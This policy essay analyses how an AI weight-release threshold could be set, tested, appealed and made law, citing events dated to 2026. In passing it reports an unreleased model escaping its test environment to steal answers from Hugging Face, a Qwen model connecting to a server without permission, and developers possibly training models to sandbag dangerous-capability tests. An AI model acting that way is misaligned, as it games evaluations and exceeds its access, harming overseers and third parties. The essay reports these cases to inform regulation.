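In a hypothetical example, testers give each model a danger score from 0 to 100, and seven developers vote on the score above which nobody may publish weights. Four of them offer only hosted models and want thresholds of 20, 25, 30 and 40. The other three publish weights and want 60, 70 and 80. Given two options, each developer votes for the one closer to the number it wants.

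| Voting rule | Where the threshold settles | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (4 of 7) | 40 | Any four developers |
| Two-thirds (5 of 7) | Somewhere from 30 to 60 | Any three developers |
| Separate majorities of hosted-only and open developers | Somewhere from 25 to 70 | Any two hosted-only developers, or any two open ones |
| Board of seven developers and ten independent members (9 of 17) | 50, if the independents agree on it | All seven developers plus two independents |

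Under simple majority voting, the developer with the middle preference decides the threshold. Three developers want a threshold below 40 and three want one above it, so neither side can change the threshold without the developer that wants 40. If that developer started publishing weights and came to prefer 65, the threshold would jump to 60. The open developers would have good reason to distrust a rule that depended so much on one company's business plan.

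A two-thirds rule protects the open developers better. Five developers would vote to lower any threshold above 60, and five would vote to raise any threshold below 30, but no change within that range can win five votes. The open developers can therefore stop the hosted-only ones from imposing 25. They can also keep a threshold of 60 in place after the other four conclude it is too high.

Requiring separate majorities, much as the web's certificate rules do, gives each side a veto and makes the threshold even harder to change. This is a serious drawback if new evidence shows that models are more dangerous than members thought.

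In the last row, independent members have a majority of three, at the upper end of what Thomas recommends. If the ten agree on 50, they can pass it without any developer's vote. The developers can defeat it only by voting together and winning over two independents. They might do so if all seven wanted a lenient threshold, but in this example they disagree too much.

### When the members cannot agree

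Until members adopt a first threshold, they can publish anything. Three developers that preferred this could block a threshold indefinitely under the two-thirds rule, so the supervisor needs a way to force a decision.

Thomas reasons that an SRO under no pressure would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. FERC can demand a standard from NERC by a deadline, but if NERC responds with a weak one, FERC can only send it back. The SEC can go further and rewrite an SRO's rules itself, although Thomas notes that it rarely does. His proposed AI supervisor would have both powers, so it could set a deadline and fall back on writing the rule itself.

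In the voting example, if the developers expected the supervisor to impose a threshold of 20, five of them would rather agree on 30. If they expected a lenient supervisor to choose 80, five would rather agree on 60. The fallback therefore breaks the deadlock, but it gives the supervisor a lot of influence over the number the developers choose.

Thomas goes further on the definition of a frontier developer, which determines who must obey the SRO and who can vote. He has the supervisor write it, because established companies could otherwise define the term to their own advantage. The same argument applies against letting hosted-only developers set a weight-release threshold.

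### What the threshold could measure

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. Google and Thomas would both start with 10^26 operations, a figure that existing regulations use and that Thomas says only a handful of models exceed. They propose using it to decide who must join the SRO, not which weights are safe to publish. Even for deciding membership, Google calls such counts both too broad and too narrow, and wants a capability test to replace them promptly.

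A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. It could still be good at hacking if its developer had trained it on the outputs of a much stronger model. Conversely, a bigger model could exceed the threshold but provide little information about weapons because its developer had filtered the training data.

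A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Google suggests asking whether the model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is much closer to the purpose of a weight-release agreement, but somebody has to turn "meaningfully" and "expert-level" into a score. A model might do well on an exam about viruses and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hacking is easier to test because testers can let the model attack a practice network and see how far it gets.

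The threshold could also measure how much risk a model adds to what people can already download. This avoids pointless restrictions, but the limit can creep upward, as it can under DeepSeek's policy. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 60, and a developer may publish anything up to 5 points higher. Four releases could raise the top score to 80 without anyone breaking the rule.

These measures would work better together. Training compute could determine which models need testing, as long as the supervisor could also order tests of a smaller model that looked dangerous. Capability could then determine which weights must stay private. If a developer outside the agreement had already published an equally dangerous model, a member could ask the supervisor for an exemption, and the threshold would stay the same.

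### Testing without the safeguards

A test can reasonably include a model's safeguards if the model is hosted, since customers cannot remove them, but not if it is open, because users can train them away at what Özcan and colleagues call minimal cost and effort. Safeguards caused little trouble in AISI's hacking tests of July 2026, which supports their claim.

A weight-release body should require something like the test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Testers would switch off any filters outside the model, train away its refusals, train it further in hacking or biology, and use the highest score it reached. On the voting example's scale, a model might score 35 with its safeguards on and 70 after this treatment. If the threshold were 50, the model would pass the ordinary test and its developer could publish it, even though any competent attacker could push it well over the limit.

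The body would also have to decide how much to spend on the extra training. Testers with enough money and data could probably make almost any large model dangerous, including some that nobody needs to restrict, but with too little they would miss what a criminal group could achieve in a month. The rules should therefore set a budget, perhaps the amount a well-funded criminal group could afford. Developers would argue about that figure as much as about the threshold, and the body would need to review it regularly as retraining became cheaper.

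### Old tests and dishonest scores

AI tests become outdated quickly, because a test cannot identify the most dangerous models once most new ones score near the maximum. The score Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym is already so high that the test could barely distinguish the model from a much better hacker. On the harder ExploitBench, scores more than doubled between two versions released two months apart.

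A score of 50 on a new, harder test does not mean the same as 50 on the old one. To adjust the threshold, the testers could run both tests on a set of older models. If the models that scored about 50 on the old test score about 20 on the new one, 20 becomes the pass mark and the permitted level of danger stays roughly the same. Without a step like this, a developer could lobby for a new test in the hope of getting a looser threshold.

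Developers might also cheat, because a company that wants to publish a model's weights would want the model to score low for danger. It could train the model to fail the published test questions while keeping the underlying skill, or to perform badly whenever the input looked like a test. Hassabis's proposal to keep the questions secret would make the first method harder. Extra training during the test would help against both, because it often brings out abilities that a model has but does not show.

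A developer's advertising is another check. Z.ai's marketing of GLM-5.3, for example, would have made it hard for the company to persuade an SRO that the model was bad at hacking. Developers' employees would also sometimes know about cheating. Thomas wants the developers' safety officers to form a committee, modelled on one at NERC, with direct access to the SRO's board. Its members might be the first to notice that a test had become too easy or that a rival's score looked implausibly low.

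### Appeals

Under Thomas's plan, a developer that disputed a result would first try to settle with the SRO's staff. If that failed, a formal ruling would follow, with appeals to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, and finally a federal court. This process is sensible for disputes about a company's safety procedures, but it could take far too long for a model that rivals might overtake in months.

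A second test would resolve many disputes faster. If repeated runs of the same test vary by about 4 points, a score of 52 does not show that a model is above a threshold of 50. The body could have a different group of testers retest every model that scores between 46 and 54, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and require the developer to keep the weights private in the meantime.

Outsiders should be able to challenge a pass as well, while there is still time to correct it. The body could announce each pass a week before the release and let researchers, other developers or the supervisor object. Rivals would be tempted to object to everything, so the body should consider only objections that present new evidence about the model, such as a retraining method the testers had not tried.

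### Should the threshold stay fixed?

A fixed threshold is predictable, so developers can plan around it years ahead. A company whose model is slightly over the limit has to make the model safer, because lobbying won't change the threshold. The threshold also doesn't loosen when a holdout releases a model.

A capability can become less dangerous over time. If software companies used the best hosted models to find and repair most of their security flaws, a hacking ability that is alarming today might be tolerable in two years. A threshold that never moved would then keep useful models private for no good reason. It could also be too lenient from the start, since nobody has much experience setting one.

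Regular revision deals with both problems, but every review is a chance to lobby. A developer whose model failed in March might spend the months before a June review campaigning for a higher threshold.

The body's staff could replace worn-out tests whenever necessary, without a vote, as long as they matched the new test's pass mark to the old one's. The board would vote on the level of danger itself, perhaps once a year. Nine of its 17 members could tighten the threshold, but relaxing it would take twelve, so the ten independents would need at least two developers to agree.

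A proposal to relax the threshold should also include evidence that defences have improved. A more dangerous model published by someone outside the agreement would not count as evidence.

Open developers could fairly complain that this favours caution. If only the seven developers voted, requiring four votes to tighten the threshold and five to relax it would keep it between 30 and 40, where the hosted-only companies want it. The bias is easier to defend on a board with an independent majority, because most members would gain nothing from keeping a competitor's weights private.

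## Whether a disaster would make the threshold compulsory

A statute could make a weight-release threshold binding on every American developer, including those that voted against it. Congress has not passed one, and some lawmakers think it will act only after a disaster. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

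This view has good historical support. In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It became law in June 1938, and manufacturers then had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, a requirement close to pre-clearance for weights.

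Disasters can also make companies want regulation. A careful firm suffers when a careless rival frightens the public, and it may prefer a national rule to the risk of a ban. Even a disaster abroad can lead Congress to tighten the law. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. Congress removed that default in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States.

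### Focusing events and ready-made proposals

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such disasters focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse is coming, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He compared how Congress reacted to oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock over who should pay for spills. Hurricanes led to much less reform, partly because few organized groups pressed Congress to prepare for the next one.

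In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon had already explained why those groups matter. Advocates work on their favourite proposals for years while they wait for a problem to attach them to. A law becomes possible when officials recognize a problem, a workable proposal is available and the political mood is favourable. Kingdon calls this a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so people who start drafting after the disaster may be too late.

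The table applies these ideas to eight American cases.

| Event | What was already available | Time to action | Result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A bill, in Congress since 1933 | 8 months | Safety evidence required before a drug goes on sale | Yes |
| Blackout, November 1965 | No bill until 1967 | 31 months | NERC | No |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | A regulator, the NRC | 9 months | INPO | No, though the NRC tightened its own rules |
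| Exxon Valdez spill, March 1989 | Bills stuck since the 1970s | 17 months | Oil Pollution Act | Yes |
| Blackout, August 2003 | Bill text agreed in 1999 | 24 months | Law making NERC's standards compulsory | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon spill, April 2010 | A regulator and its draft rule of 2009 | 6 months for the rule, 11 for the Center | Safety rule; Center for Offshore Safety | The rule, but not the Center |
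| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Proposals for wider background checks on gun buyers | Senate vote after 4 months | The bill failed | No |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | More than a decade of data-security bills | None | No general data-security law | No |

A bill, proposal or draft rule already existed in six of the eight cases, and four of those six led to binding rules. In the other two cases, the industry responded mainly by setting up a voluntary body.

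After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook, a proposal on background checks for gun buyers was ready, but it won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. After hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files but did not set general security standards for companies holding such data.

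The table is not a random sample, so its success rate is weak evidence about the next disaster. People remember some disasters because they led to famous laws, and forget others that changed nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 40 disasters each led to a law. Someone who starts from the laws will find a disaster behind every one, although only a quarter of the disasters produced a law. In the electricity industry, the 2005 law followed a blackout, but the blackouts of 1965 and 1996 had not produced a mandate.

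### The oil industry's two responses

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The year before, the federal offshore regulator had proposed making companies adopt parts of a safety-management system that the industry recommended but did not enforce. Six months after the explosion, the regulator made the whole system compulsory. The House passed a broad drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it.

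In January 2011 the presidential commission that investigated the spill recommended that the industry also create a safety body like INPO, independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. Two months later the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. The Center shares lessons from accidents and helps companies improve their safety systems, but companies do not have to join and it cannot fine them. It became more important after 2013, when the regulator required accredited outside auditors for those systems and the Center became the organization that accredits them.

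The binding rule came quickly because an agency already had both the legal power and a draft. No American agency has both for model weights. CAISI can test models but cannot forbid a release. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's hosted models in June, but those controls have traditionally not covered material that its owner makes public.

### What followed the Hugging Face breach

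The AI incidents of 2026 provide a partial test of whether disasters lead to rules. In July, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing with its guardrails turned off broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies and tried to access an Australian government site (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*).

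Companies reacted first. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model after internal tests, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development on 12 September and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

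Congress had many proposals but could not agree on one. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch", and Senator Rand Paul objected (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

On 29 September Warner tried to pass a stronger bill in the same way. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards, and required developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms that Senator Ted Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted federal limits on state AI laws and a role for independent judges.

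One senator could stop each bill because its sponsor had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner's bill could still pass by the normal route, but it did not yet have a number and would probably have to go through the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

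Cruz was also negotiating a bipartisan bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. The bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and involve federal courts in blocking unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 10 September the senators looked ready to introduce it within a week (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026), but by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

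Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord the day Cruz objected. Roll Call reports that the Republican House speaker praised the industry's statement of principles after the White House meeting and did not commit to legislation. Utilities had likewise offered a voluntary council in the 1960s, when Congress was considering giving the government more authority over reliability.

The November elections changed the politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the result is less of a mandate for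 a weight-release rule than it sounds.

President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and he has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted in favour, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republicans even to reach the 60 Senate votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a bill.

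Some Republicans might help. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. But Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that on 2 December House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

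Other scandals compete for lawmakers' attention. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. Lau and colleagues report that the affair strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter controls on chip exports. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may pass such controls before the new members arrive, so the first binding rule of this period could be about chips.

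It is too early to conclude from 2026 that the disaster theory has failed. By December, five months had passed since the incidents, and the law that followed the 2003 blackout took 24 months. A similar delay would last until July 2028, which is long compared with the four to seven months by which open models trail the best hosted ones. The incidents were also much smaller than the disasters in the table. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents leading labs have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

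The July breach was also a poor argument for restricting open weights, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and Hugging Face used an open one to investigate. A disaster builds support for the proposal that seems to address its cause, and the proposal that fit this breach was tighter control over companies' internal testing.

### Tracing a disaster to an open model

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. It could name the model publicly only after OpenAI came forward five days later. A developer that hosts its model can search its own records. That is also how Anthropic discovered, according to CBS News, that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. If criminals run a published model on their own machines, the developer has no such records.

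Investigators can sometimes identify an open model anyway. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 hacking operations in August and September 2026 against at least 19 organizations. In one, the attackers gained access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, established that 13 operations used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and 12 used two DeepSeek models. The researchers could apparently read detailed logs that the attackers' software had kept and that a more careful group might have deleted.

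Even then, it is hard to say how much a threshold would have helped. The attackers switched between models, so if one had been withheld, they might just have used another. The researchers concluded that AI had let a small team attack more targets without making the attacks more sophisticated.

A biological attack would be sudden and frightening enough to get Congress's attention. But investigators might not learn that an AI model had helped unless they caught the attacker and recovered his computer, which could take months.

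Hacking may cause a long series of smaller losses that never becomes a focusing event. Some experts called October 2026 "Black October". That month, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind many of the world's websites, announced serious flaws that security researchers had found with AI's help. Reports also described hackers using AI to attack hundreds of organizations (Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*).

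In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He had pointed out that little visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which he considered comparably capable. After Black October he largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous, and he now expects a period of expensive turbulence. If he is right, a threshold for hacking is less urgent than its supporters think, and Congress is less likely to impose one.

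The PHP flaws could have caused a bigger disaster. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* points out that researchers reported them privately in August, which gave the maintainers two months to prepare a fix. Criminals who found similar flaws with an open model would not report them. But Congress faces little pressure when defenders prevent a disaster.

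People may also blame AI for accidents it did not cause. In November, outages halted American flights and disrupted Microsoft's email and JPMorgan Chase's banking services. Many people suspected a common cause, but Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only one recent outage to AI. That outage affected an internal system at the National Security Agency, which was patching a flaw that researchers had found with AI's help. The homeland security secretary blamed the wider outages on ageing computers. Congress can legislate without proof, so a wrong diagnosis might still produce a rule, though perhaps not one that addressed weights.

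If investigators traced a disaster to an open model, its developer might well be Chinese. Congress could then ban Chinese models and leave American companies free to publish equally dangerous ones. Such a ban might increase demand for American open weights. Some lawmakers already worry mainly about Chinese control. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that two senators cited a test in which a Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without permission.

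The dangerous model would also still be available. In 1937 the FDA recovered nearly all of the elixir that patients had not yet taken, but no agency could collect every copy of a published model. If Congress set the threshold at the level of the model that caused the disaster, developers would object that people could already download something just as dangerous. A higher threshold would allow developers to release more models as dangerous as that one. The lower threshold would be better if defences could catch up, because the published model would become less useful to attackers over time and the ban would keep newer models from replacing it.

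### An SRO, an agency or a ban

The AI bills that senators tried to pass in September would not have created an SRO. Warner would give the main powers to a government board. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. That would be hard to prove for weights, because the danger depends on what strangers will do with them. The framework behind the draft covers only developers with large AI revenues or research budgets, so a small company could publish a dangerous model without breaking its rules.

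A disaster could make self-regulation harder to defend. Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored the bill with Warner, has already asked whether companies heading for huge stock-market listings would put safety above their share price. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, is more open to self-regulation. He suggested finding out which self-imposed rules the industry could work under, perhaps with some form of certification.

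A ban on open releases would be the simplest law to write, and Congress might pass one without intending to. Several bills would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Developers can't shut down a model whose weights they have published, so a strict version of this requirement would prohibit open releases of every model it covered, including those well below any sensible danger threshold. Open-weight developers who oppose a negotiated threshold may face a much worse rule after a disaster.

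If a disaster comes soon, Congress seems most likely to turn to an agency, because the bills already before it rely on one. An SRO would have a better chance of being chosen if it had already been testing models for a year or two and had failed some of its own members' models. Congress could then give the SRO legal power, as it did with NERC. If the SRO had approved the model that caused the disaster, Congress would probably replace the SRO.

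### What would have to be ready

A complete bill, including the threshold, the tests and the penalties, would have to be written before a disaster. It would need the support of at least some open-weight developers, because NERC's text passed in 2005 with industry support. Supporters in both parties would also have to agree on state laws and the role of the courts, which divided Cruz and Warner.

The bill should include an emergency power to stop releases while the supervisor prepares the full system, which took 22 months in NERC's case. Otherwise some developers would rush to release their weights before the system took effect.

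Investigators would need a way to identify the model the attackers used. Congress could create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to assess incidents, but lawmakers, even with good contacts, are a poor substitute for technical staff who can examine seized computers. Testers should also measure the capabilities of every major open model when it is published and keep the results, so that investigators could quickly judge whether it was capable of the attack.

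The United States would also need an arrangement with China before a Chinese model caused a disaster. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. They could use it to share evidence about an attack and ask each other to stop the next release, but neither has promised to.
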